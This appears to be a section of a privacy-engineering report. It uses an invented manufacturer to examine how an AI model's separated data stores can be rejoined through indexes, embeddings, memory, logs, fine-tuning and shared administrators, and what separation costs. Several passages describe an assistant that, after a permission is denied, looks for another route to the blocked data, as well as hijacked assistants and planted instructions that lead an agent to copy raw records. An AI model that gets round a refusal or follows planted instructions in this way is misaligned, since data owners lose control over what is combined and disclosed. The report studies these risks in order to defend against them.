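The k-anonymity rule sets a minimum group size, k, by requiring every record to share its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others. According to *PrivMeSA* (2026), the US Medicare agency withholds figures that cover fewer than 11 patients. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) notes that Ontario's privacy commissioner has used a risk threshold of 0.09, or roughly one chance in 11.

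With a minimum group size of 11, Tarnbrook's content store would have to blank out the details of about 97% of customers, because there are 400 equally likely combinations and only about 3% of customers share theirs with ten or more others. Without the tier there are 80 combinations of about 25 customers each, and nearly all of them meet the minimum.

Even a large group can reveal what its members have in common. If all 25 customers in a group have reported defect 4, a competitor who knows that Northquay is in the group learns that Northquay reported it. Outside data also shrinks groups, since a distributor who supplied 24 of the 25 customers can rule those out and is left with one.

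Free text has no columns to group by, but Tarnbrook could count how many customers a ticket might plausibly have come from. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* proposes a simulated attacker that produces a shortlist of candidates designed to include the right person at a chosen level of confidence. Tarnbrook would withhold or further redact any ticket whose list is too short. The list reflects only the outside data that Tarnbrook gave the simulated attacker, and a real attacker may know more.

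Alphabet's rule of deleting rare terms would work badly for Tarnbrook. With only 2,000 customers, a port or warehouse would seldom appear in the tickets of more than 50 of them, so the rule would remove those names. But it would also remove mentions of faults that few customers had reported, which are the ones the engineers most need to find early.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects totals by adding random noise to them, so that the answer would be almost equally likely if any one customer's data were missing. For any two databases D and D′ that differ in one customer, and any set S of possible answers, the method M that produces the answers must satisfy

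P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65. Someone who thought it 50% likely that Northquay had complained could be at most 62% sure after one answer, even if they already knew every other customer's data.

The noise makes answers less accurate. For a count of customers, the usual noise has an average size of 1/ε, which is 2 here. An error of 2 hardly matters in a count of 1,000 but makes a count of 5 nearly useless. In the north-east example, each total would be off by about 2 and their difference by about 3, which is enough to hide the single complaint.

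The privacy losses add up over repeated answers. If Tarnbrook allows a total ε of 1 for 100 questions, each gets 0.01, and the average error rises to 100 in a region with 250 customers. The store should also give a repeated question the same noisy answer every time, or the asker could average the noise away. Lahjouji and Colaco describe first setting the accuracy a decision needs, then using the smallest ε that achieves it. That suits a forecast of spare parts, but not the head of support's task, which requires knowing which customers to ring.

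Lermen and colleagues argue that k-anonymity and differential privacy were designed for structured databases and do not account for attacks by language models. Differential privacy's limit on disclosure holds whatever the attacker knows or uses, but it covers only answers to which noise has been added. It does not protect a complaint that an engineer reads in its original form. The noise also does not hide facts about a whole group. If the totals show that nearly every controller in one batch drifts, anyone who knows that Northquay bought from that batch can infer that its controllers probably drift.

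### Limits on cumulative queries

Limiting how many questions each person may ask would slow an attacker who needs hundreds of totals, but two totals were enough to expose Northquay's complaint. A store can do better by refusing a question if its group of customers differs from an earlier question's group by only a few. It has to check earlier questions from all users, because two colleagues could ask one each. If the store looks at the answers to decide whether to refuse, the refusal can itself reveal information. Tarnbrook can avoid this by comparing only which customers are in each group.

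A limit cannot account for what the attacker already knows. A former account manager who remembers that 30 other customers complained needs only the first total to work out whether the remaining customer did too.

Query limits and noise constrain a hijacked assistant, but not a thief who has copied the content store or an intruder who copies tickets from the host's memory. Against them, Tarnbrook has to rely on what it removed or coarsened before the tickets reached the store.

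## Which copies and shared controls undo the separation?

A thief who finds a saved copy of the joined records doesn't need to match them by region or writing style. Ordinary software saves such copies for speed, convenience or record-keeping. Tarnbrook could split every ticket correctly and still have names and complaints together in a search index, a log or an old database. A single administrator's account may also open all three stores.

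### The search index and its embeddings

A company-wide search index is a copy of the text in every connected system, arranged for quick searching. If Tarnbrook's indexing software reads the identity, content and mapping stores, the index holds the contents of all three under one login. Leaving out the mapping store isn't enough. Suppose the ticket system emails the head of support the customer's name and the first line of the complaint for each new ticket. The index copies her mailbox too, so it still links customers to their complaints.

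The search administrator can read the whole index, and so can anyone who steals its key. Other employees can read it through the search box unless software checks their permissions. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed governance design for company AI, requires that check at each retrieval because a search by meaning can return text that the original application would hide. The check limits a hijacked assistant to one employee's permissions but does not protect against a stolen index key. Tarnbrook therefore needs a separate index and key for each store, and notices that leave out the customer's name.

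Search by meaning relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often 1,000 or more, that a model computes from a passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Some companies store embeddings instead of text because they assume nobody can turn the numbers back into words.

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested that assumption with a method called vec2text. One model guesses the text from its embedding. A second model compares the guess's embedding with the original and revises the guess, up to five times. The attacker needs the stored embeddings and access to the same embedding service. The table shows how often the method recovered the entire text, ignoring capitalization, from 800 samples of each type.

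| Text of 60 to 80 characters | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base (open model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health-related texts were prompts, such as questions about symptoms, whose repetitive wording may have made them easier to recover. The researchers didn't measure how often names or numbers survived, or how much the models could have guessed without the embedding. Training the two models for OpenAI's embeddings took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, which a determined competitor could afford.

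"This is Marta at Northquay, the display on unit 6 is wrong again" has 64 characters, so it falls within the tested range. If Tarnbrook computes embeddings before redaction, a thief may be able to recover the name even though the stored text no longer contains it. A ticket and the email that caused it have nearly the same embedding, so a thief might also be able to pair them by finding the closest embeddings, without recovering any words.

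One published defence multiplies every embedding v by a secret positive number c. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by dividing each list by its length:

cv / |cv| = v / |v|

Keeping the embedding service private may not help much, since *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an attack designed to work without querying it. Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving embeddings the same access controls and retention limits as their source text. Tarnbrook should also compute embeddings only from redacted text.

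### Conversation history and memory

An approved join is supposed to happen in the context window, which empties when the session ends. But saved conversations and long-term memory, the notes an assistant keeps between sessions, can preserve the joined data for months.

An assistant can also form a new join from memories that were harmless when it saved them. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. A later session includes a public directory showing that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. When the user then asks for a packing list, the assistant may mention the counselling, even though the task doesn't require it.

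The researchers wrote 288 invented cases of this kind and ran them through six memory systems, with the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, writing the answers. They counted a case as disclosed if at least two of three answers stated the whole sensitive fact about the right person. The six systems disclosed the fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, even though the model had instructions not to volunteer private facts. When given the full conversations, the model disclosed it in 22.9%.

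The researchers then replaced the names and identifiers that connected the memories with labels unique to each statement. In 207 cases where the service, place and date all stayed visible, disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with one memory system and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another. This is direct evidence for giving each ticket its own pseudonym, because only the links between the facts disappeared. Across all the cases, however, the share of requests that the model refused at least in part roughly doubled. Language models did the scoring, with no systematic human check.

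If staff share an assistant's memory, data joined for one person can reach a colleague. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a research group's assistant that saves one scientist's preferred methods in a shared playbook, then reveals her unpublished research direction when a colleague asks what the group is doing. In *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that serve several people, adding a shared store raised the rate at which information became visible to the wrong people from 11.0% to 36.5%. With private memory only, the rate was 10.1%.

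Tarnbrook should give each employee a separate memory store and send every new entry through the release gate. The gate should block any entry that combines a customer's name with a complaint or defect.

### Caches and exports

A cache saves recent answers for reuse. If it looks up answers by the question alone, a new recruit who repeats the head of support's question receives her grid, and no request reaches a store that could refuse it. Tarnbrook can include the person and their current permissions in the lookup, or keep joined answers out of the cache. Permissions may be cached too, and Das says that an earlier decision must not authorise a later join merely because it was valid when it was made.

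Once joined data is exported, the stores' access controls no longer protect it. Exports include the spreadsheet of the grid, a shared chat, the nightly copy in a reporting database and the copy of real tickets that developers use for testing. Anyone who can open the folder or database can read the copy. For most reports, Tarnbrook can export pseudonyms and fill in names only for the final recipient. Test systems can use invented customers. Where staff need real names, the file should go through the release gate and have an owner and a deletion date.

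### Logs

A prompt log records what staff asked and what the assistant received and answered. An audit log records who opened what. Security staff, the log administrator and often an outside vendor can read both. Das warns that if a log contains both the retrieved names and the retrieved content, anyone who holds it can link them again.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often AI agents leaked sensitive data into logs, shared memory and internal messages during simulated health, finance, legal and corporate tasks. The study gave agents a median of 29 sensitive fields per task, of which the task needed 3, and counted disclosure of any other field as a leak. In a sample of 100 scenarios per model, all five models leaked into logs more than 60% of the time. In a larger test of 4,979 runs with two cooperating agents, 46.7% of runs leaked into shared memory.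 In 41.7% of runs, an internal message or the shared memory contained a leak but the final answer did not, so checking only answers would have missed it.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may leak less. A leak here means that an unnecessary field was present, whether or not an outsider could read it. In a smaller test of 120 scenarios, a filter on messages and memory cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4% but lowered task success by 4.7 points.

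Even a log without any text can replace the mapping store. Suppose each of Tarnbrook's stores logs the pseudonym it looked up and the number of the permit. When the assistant looks up one customer, the identity store logs a81f and the content store logs 3d07 under the same permit number. Anyone who reads both logs has a row of the mapping table. If the assistant makes 30 such lookups a day for 100 days, for customers chosen at random, the chance that a given customer never comes up is

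(1 − 1/2000)^3000 ≈ 22%

The two logs would therefore link about 1,560 of the 2,000 customers.

Das suggests logging digests instead of joined views, but an attacker can guess a short, predictable record from its digest as easily as a customer number from its plain hash. It would be better for each store to keep its own log under its own key and replace the permit number with a pseudonym specific to that store. With a second person's approval, an investigator could match the logs.

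### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller set of documents, such as a company's own, so that it learns their contents and style. The model may later repeat or paraphrase those documents to anyone who uses it. An output filter can't reliably stop this, because it can't identify the document an answer came from.

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document in its fine-tuning data. To apply this rule, the researchers draw a graph that links each document to the people or groups allowed to read it. A safe choice of training documents and users forms a biclique, in which every chosen person or group is linked to every chosen document. The researchers work at Microsoft, which offers a version of the method in Copilot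 Tuning.

Suppose everyone at Tarnbrook may read 200 product manuals. Engineers, account managers and the head of support may read the 12,000 tickets, while engineers, the quality manager and the head of support may read the 6 defect reports. Counting each role as one group gives these choices:

| Fine-tune on | Documents | Groups that may use the model | Lines in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals | 200 | All 4 | 800 |
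| Manuals and tickets | 12,200 | 3, without the quality manager | 36,600 |
| Manuals and defect reports | 206 | 3, without the account managers | 618 |

Microsoft's method tries each existing list of readers and picks the choice with the most lines, which here is the second. A model for the whole company could learn only from the manuals. Adding documents makes a model more useful but reduces the number of people who may use it, and building a separate model for every group costs more.

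The rule also depends on permissions at the time of training. If Tarnbrook later stops account managers from reading tickets, the model will still contain what it learned from the tickets, so the company has to withdraw the model from the account managers or train a new one.

Like Okta's rule for shared channels, this rule doesn't cover joins, so it would let engineers use a model trained on both tickets and defect reports. Such a model might have learned which complaints go with which defects, and could reveal those matches without any store checking a release condition. Tarnbrook should not put defect reports and tickets in the same fine-tuning set, and should never train on the mapping store.

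### One administrator for every store

Independent control also fails if a single service or team can open stores that otherwise have separate credentials. Tarnbrook might have four such points:

- **The identity provider.** This service signs staff in to every system. Its administrator can reset the passwords of the people who run the three stores and then sign in as each of them.
- **The cloud administrator.** An account that manages the company's whole cloud service can usually grant itself access to any store in it.
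- **The key service.** Each store may have its own encryption key, but someone who can change the rules for requesting keys can request all three.
- **The support team.** A technician who repairs every store, or restores every backup, can read every store.

None of these people needs the assistant, and a thief who steals one of their accounts doesn't need it either. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance each year of stealing any one store's credential, and the thefts are unrelated. The chance of stealing all three is

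0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%

In this invented example, if one administrator's account opens all three stores and has a 2% chance of being stolen, the risk that an attacker opens all three is about 2%, or 160 times the risk without the shared account. Adding a fourth store under the same account wouldn't reduce that risk.

A central access-control service can itself hold relationship data. *Beyond Zero* (2026) proposes one that uses AI to maintain a live map of staff, their work and the company's assets, drawn from personnel and project systems. At Tarnbrook, that map would show which engineers work on which defects, so it would need the same protection as the mapping store.

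Tarnbrook can't remove every shared administrator, but it can keep them from accessing the mapping store. The store could have its own sign-in, encryption key and backups, and require two people to recover access. Das suggests a similar split with an outside vendor: the vendor runs the model, and the customer keeps the links and the keys that unseal the model's output.

### Old connections

A new, controlled path does not protect the data if the old one still works. Before the split, Tarnbrook's sales report might have read the ticket database every night through its own login. If that login still works, a thief who finds it in a script gets all 12,000 tickets with names attached. Das lists old credentials, direct database connections, debugging interfaces and saved secrets among the paths a company must close.

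Gradual migration leaves a similar gap. Das would let a company split an old record when somebody first opens it. If Tarnbrook's staff open 3,000 old tickets in the first year, the other 9,000 stay whole. Tarnbrook could instead split all the old tickets in one batch, delete the original database and its login, and make the stores accept connections only from the approved services.

### Finding the failures

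Das gives four tests for operators. He doesn't report that any company has run them, so the results below are examples of what Tarnbrook might find.

| Das's test | What Tarnbrook tries | A possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's host cannot produce a joined record without a current permit | Search from the host, without a permit, for Northquay's complaints | The stores refuse, but the mail index returns a ticket notice with the name |
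| Every output that leaves has a receipt and a used-up permission | Compare a day's messages, files and tool calls with the receipts | 412 outputs and 409 receipts, because three staff exported chats |
| A changed recipient or text leads to refusal | Approve a message, then change one character | The mail gateway refuses |
| Nobody can finish a failed session by another route | Let the mapping store refuse a join, then try again through a file export | The reporting database supplies the join |

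The first test has to include the index, memory, caches and logs, because a company that checked only the three stores would pass even if those copies undid the separation. All four tests concern the assistant and its outputs, so they would not cover the identity provider's administrator.

To find shared control, Tarnbrook can run the independent-control test on every credential it has issued. Part of the result might look like this:

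| Starting credential | Identity | Content | Links | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's token for the content store | No | Yes | No | Works as designed |
| Sales report's login | Yes | Yes | Yes | Opens the old ticket database |
| Log viewer | No | Yes | Yes | Reads prompts and both stores' permit numbers |
| Identity provider's administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can reset every store's password |

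Tarnbrook should test each credential as well as read its settings, because a forgotten login may not appear on any settings page. Only the first row passes. The log viewer has no names yet, but access to the identity store would be enough to complete the join.

Testers can plant fake records to find where joined data ends up. Tarnbrook could invent a customer called Ellerfoss Chilled Storage with a complaint about a buzzing alarm, and put the name in the identity store, the complaint in the content store and the link in the mapping store. After the head of support asks the assistant about Ellerfoss, testers search every copy for the name and the complaint together. The two should appear together only in her approved view. Testers should also sign in as a new recruit and ask the same question.

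*Who Remembers What?* (2026) tests agents' memory in a similar way. It plants invented private facts in ordinary-looking files, then checks whether an agent opens the file, whether the fact reaches the software that writes memories, and whether it ends up in the user's own memory or somebody else's. Checking each stage shows where a fix is needed. Tarnbrook could plant a different invented customer for each route, such as chat, export and nightly report, so that a leaked name identifies the route.

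Searching for the exact words would miss most leaks. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' tests, a search for planted markers caught 8% of leaks, and adding patterns for items such as card numbers raised the share to 18%. Adding a language model that looked for paraphrases raised it to 93.4%, but the combined method wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean passages. At that rate, 50,000 clean log entries would produce 2,400 false alarms. Tarnbrook could first use embeddings to pick out entries close in meaning to the planted complaint, then have a model check only those.

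Finally, testers should delete Ellerfoss and search again. According to *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), no method has yet certified the clean-up of copies derived from an agent's memories, so deleting the original record does not prove that its summaries and index entries are gone. Testers should also search a restored backup, because restoring one can bring back a join that Tarnbrook has removed everywhere else.

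## What does separation cost in usefulness?

Tarnbrook's controls also hinder legitimate work. When they stop an attacker from using the assistant to combine two stores, they often stop the head of support too, and each exception takes someone's time.

### The case for joined data

Many of the questions that staff most want answered need data from several stores. Before Northquay renews its contract, its account manager wants to know what the customer has bought, what went wrong, what Tarnbrook promised by email and whether Northquay pays on time. The answers are in the customer database, the tickets, the mail and the invoices. Without an assistant, she either spends an afternoon searching each system or skips the check.

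Vendors offer a single view of the company as the remedy. In Neo4j's *The enterprise knowledge layer*, the head of risk at a fictional bank asks who is accountable for small-business lending and gets three different answers within a minute. The organisation chart still shows someone who has left. Neo4j, which sells graph databases, proposes loading the bank's units, roles, people and reporting lines into one graph that staff and AI agents can query. It argues that an agent needs to know whose authority it is acting under and whom to ask when it is unsure. Separated stores need similar information, because Tarnbrook's mapping store can't send a join request to the right people for approval unless some system records who owns the tickets and the defect reports. But those ownership records don't have to include customers' names or complaints.

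Companies also complain about the separation they already have. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) cites surveys in which 72% of organisations keep data in separate silos and 82% say that silos disrupt critical work. Its researchers also talked to six companies that were building data agents and found that the data for a question could be spread over several databases, with the same customer's identifier written differently in each. Tarnbrook's pseudonyms deliberately make identifiers differ between databases, and only the mapping store can match them.

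### How many tasks need several sources

Researchers can rarely use real company data, so they test assistants on invented companies. The share of questions that need several sources varies widely with the design of the test:

- Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *SynthCorp*, generated 256 tasks, of which 80% combine a database query with evidence from documents or a data catalogue.
- Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MMEnterprise-Bench*, wrote 1,526 answerable questions, of which 30% draw on more than one type of source, such as chat and email.
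- Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, built 360 of their 500 questions from a single document, although their invented company keeps its data in nine systems.

None of these shares shows how often real staff ask such questions.

Current assistants do much worse when the evidence is scattered. In Lee and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 83.3% of questions that needed one text record and 51.5% of those that needed several. Part of that gap came from the search, which returned ten records per question and found 41.3% of the needed evidence. With 100 records per question, the model's accuracy over the whole test rose from 52.6% to 75.9%. In *WinSyn* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026), which used only emails, assistants built on the newest models still averaged below 80% on each of four datasets. On the long business tasks in *BizAgentBench*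 (2026), Claude Opus 5 reached the goal without breaking a rule in 64.0% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 61.3%, though those scores don't show how many sources each task needed.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring what an assistant loses when a company narrows its access. Giving a model one relevant document as well as the database's structure raised accuracy by 9 to 17 points, and letting it search in several steps added another 12 to 20. Zhang's team had deliberately put business rules in the documents, such as a memo excluding staff discounts from revenue, so a model without the documents was bound to fail.

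Separation would block fewer questions than these tests suggest, because Tarnbrook splits its data by kind and not by application. For example, an engineer who asks which complaints fit the sensor-drift defect needs two sources but no customer names. And if assistants correctly answer only about half of the questions whose answers are scattered across sources, some refusals don't lose a correct answer. As models improve, they will get more of these questions right, so forbidding a join will probably lose more correct answers.

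### CI-Work: sending only what the recipient should see

Tarnbrook could avoid this loss of usefulness by giving the assistant everything and relying on the model to hold back what a recipient shouldn't see. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this in 125 simulated office tasks. In each, an employee tells an assistant to send something to a particular person. The assistant searches email, chat, calendars and other tools, which together hold eight relevant entries. Four are essential to the task. The other four are sensitive, because they concern the same subject but would be inappropriate to send to that recipient.

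In one example, a manager who has been considering delaying a programmer's promotion wants to send him a summary of the problems in his recent code. The tasks are split equally among messages to superiors, subordinates, peers, other parts of the organisation and outsiders. The sensitive entries are of nine types, from legal and personnel records to office gossip.

The table gives each model's average over the five kinds of recipient. The last column counts a task if the message disclosed any sensitive entry.

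| Model | Essential entries sent | Sensitive entries sent | Tasks with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 95.0% | 26.7% | 50.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 87.7% | 22.0% | 42.6% |
| o3 | 92.8% | 13.4% | 32.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 96.2% | 14.6% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 11.2% | 27.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.6% | 12.1% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 8.8% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.9% | 8.4% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.1% | 6.1% | 15.8% |

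The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The results name Grok-3, but an appendix lists Grok-4. A language model, GPT-5.2, judged what each message disclosed. When it disagreed with human reviewers, it usually missed a disclosure, so the true disclosure rates are probably somewhat higher.

Models that sent more of the essential entries also tended to send more of the sensitive ones. The correlation was moderate, at 0.40 across the 45 combinations of model and kind of recipient, and accounts for only 16% of the variation. GPT-4.1 and Grok-3 sent almost the same share of essential entries, but Grok-3 disclosed something sensitive in twice as many tasks.

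Instructions to be careful reduced disclosure, but they also led GPT-5 to leave out more essential information. Telling it to withhold sensitive information cut the share of tasks with a disclosure from 27.8% to 21.3%, and the share of essential entries it sent fell from 93.0% to 81.0%. When it was told to consider the relationship between sender and recipient, it disclosed sensitive information in 22.1% of tasks and sent 84.9% of essential entries. More reasoning helped only slightly. Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger ones sent more essential entries and more sensitive ones.

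Pressure from the user had a larger effect. When users listed the information they wanted covered, the share of tasks with a disclosure nearly doubled. But in the published example of such an instruction, the manager tells the assistant to mention the delayed promotion, so this result partly reflects the assistant following instructions.

A store that withholds sensitive entries could avoid the trade-off, because the model can't disclose what it never received and has less reason to be cautious with the rest. The rule then has to tell the two kinds apart. Three office workers who judged a sample of the entries agreed with one another, in pairs, on only 81% to 89% of them. Suppose Tarnbrook's rule wrongly withheld one essential entry in ten, independently of the others. The chance that a task with four essential entries would lose at least one is

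1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 34%

### Refused and incomplete answers

After a refusal, the head of support at least knows that she has to find the answer another way, but an incomplete answer can mislead her. If the content store silently leaves out the tickets from one region, the assistant may report that 12 customers have complained when the real number is 19.

Models don't reliably detect that information is missing. Lee and colleagues included 87 questions that their records could not answer. With ten records per question, GPT-5.6 Sol handled 65.5% of these correctly and Gemini 3.8 Flash 87.4%. The missing records in this test never existed, whereas Tarnbrook's stores would withhold real ones, but the gap is the same for the assistant. The store should therefore return a notice that it withheld records, and ordinary software should add that notice to the answer. For the most sensitive data, even the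 notice discloses that a matching record exists.

The defences in earlier sections also cause some legitimate requests to fail. In the split-table experiment, for instance, the holders' suspicion of the asker cut success on harmless requests by up to 13 points. Label checks halved an ordinary assistant's score on AgentDojo.

### Delay

Checks add little delay if the stores can make them at the same time. If n stores take t1, t2, and so on up to tn to decide, then

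one after another: t1 + t2 + ... + tn

all at once: the largest of t1, t2, ..., tn

If a query takes 20 milliseconds in the identity store, 60 in the content store and 90 in the defect tracker, running the three in sequence takes 170 milliseconds and running them in parallel takes 90. As with the timings for Das's design, either delay is small compared with the time the model takes to write an answer.

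A join fails if any store it needs is down, even when the checks run in parallel. If each of four stores is up 99.9% of the time and their failures are unrelated, all four are up 99.6% of the time. Joins across all four are then unavailable for about 2.9 hours a month, compared with 0.7 hours of downtime for a single store.

The same arithmetic applies to human approvals, which take much longer. If the head of support takes 10 minutes to answer a request and the quality manager takes 25, asking them in turn takes 35 minutes and asking them together takes 25. Companies that require two approvals should send both requests at once.

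### Five hundred approvals a day

Suppose Tarnbrook has 500 staff who each make 20 requests a day, and 5% of those requests need a join that no existing rule covers.

500 × 20 × 0.05 = 500 approvals a day

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how long people take to approve or refuse an AI agent's requests and how often they decide wrongly. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from a simulated agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so only the file's history shows the problem.

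Each volunteer saw one of four screens. The last column multiplies the median time by Tarnbrook's 500 approvals.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Time for 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 2.3 hours |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 3.3 hours |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 5.4 hours |
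| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 4.6 hours |

Only 20 people used each screen, so the difference between the last two could be chance. Better information clearly helped, but with it people took longer and refused more legitimate requests. With the last screen, Tarnbrook's approvers would wrongly refuse about 71 of the 500 requests if all were legitimate, and would still approve one harmful request in four. They would probably do worse in practice, because harmful requests would be rare and approvers would stop expecting them.

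Waiting for decisions takes more time than making them. If staff wait 10 minutes on average, the 500 requests add up to about 83 hours of waiting a day, although people can do other work in the meantime.

Tarnbrook can reduce the number of approvals by approving common joins in advance. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that letting its programming assistant act freely inside a sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%. The same cut would leave Tarnbrook with 80 approvals a day. But a sandbox limits which files and networks a program can reach, and those limits are easier to specify than which facts the assistant may combine. Companies can also let a model decide approvals. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) notes that commercial agents often offer this as the only alternative to repeated prompts, and that users may have little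 control over how the model decides.

### Writing and updating the rules

Setting permission rules in advance saves people work only if they are willing to make the decisions then. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people who don't work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 scripted actions, which took about 11 minutes. One group of 35 first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

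The rules reduced prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but the group that wrote them didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing. That group also stopped only about 40% of actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% in a group that approved every action separately. Most of the unwanted actions went ahead because people approved them when asked. Yan added some participants to the rule-writing group without random assignment, and a member of the public planning a trip has less reason to be careful than the owner of a company's customer records. Still, if Tarnbrook's data owners mark most joins "ask", they will have to write the rules and still handle the 500 approvals.

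Somebody also has to keep the rules current. If Tarnbrook has 40 scopes and two owners spend 20 minutes on each every quarter, that takes

40 × 2 × 4 × 20 = 6,400 minutes

or about 107 hours a year. This is small compared with the approvals, so a company that saves money by reviewing its rules less often is economising in the wrong place.

### What staff do when the assistant refuses

If the assistant refuses the grid on Thursday morning, the head of support may export the account list and the tickets, copy the defect reports, and paste all three into her personal chatbot account. Tarnbrook's data would then be joined in an outside service with no release gate, log or deletion date, which is worse than letting the assistant join it.

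The available evidence about workarounds comes from programmers and concerns approval prompts, not pasted data. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems involving AI agents and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the agent had acted on automatic approval. Some users had turned the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. Programmers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Office staff usually can't switch off a company's controls, so they have more reason to take the data elsewhere.

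The assistant may also try to get around a refusal. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to try other paths after a user denies a permission. If the mapping store denies a request for a ticket's sender, Tarnbrook's assistant might search the mail for a message about the same fault.

Tarnbrook can look for workarounds in its logs, for example by checking whether people make large exports within an hour of being refused. It should treat a cluster of these as a sign that a rule is missing, since punishing staff would mostly teach them to wait longer before exporting. Refusal messages should name someone who can approve the join and give the usual approval time.

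### Which joins are cheap to forbid

Forbidding a join reduces usefulness only slightly if few people need the join or if ordinary software can do it later, outside the model. It reduces usefulness a lot if the join depends on reading text, because a person then has to read the text instead.

The head of support's grid contains both kinds. Matching 12,000 tickets to 6 defects by hand would take 200 hours at a minute a ticket. Looking up the senders of the 30 tickets that match would take 2.5 hours at 5 minutes each. Tarnbrook should therefore let the assistant match complaints to defects but keep it from learning the customers' names, which a delivery service or a person can add afterwards.

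| Join | Cost of forbidding it | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar entries with invoices | Almost none, since hardly anyone asks | Refuse |
| Every ticket with every customer | Low, since most reports need only totals | Refuse |
| Complaints with defect reports, without names | High, since only a model can do it quickly | Allow for engineers and the head of support |
| One open ticket with its customer | High, since the support desk needs it for every call | Allow for that ticket only |
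| Major accounts with defects | High on the few days when somebody needs it | Require a second person's approval |
| Everything about one customer | High, and hard to predict | Limit to the manager's own customers, without defect reports |

The last row is the account manager's question about Northquay's renewal. She can't say beforehand which records will matter, so a narrow scope would leave out something useful. Tarnbrook can limit her to one customer at a time, which protects the other 1,999, but a hijacked assistant in her session could still combine everything she is allowed to see about Northquay. If an unannounced defect is causing Northquay's complaints, the rule will also keep her from finding out.
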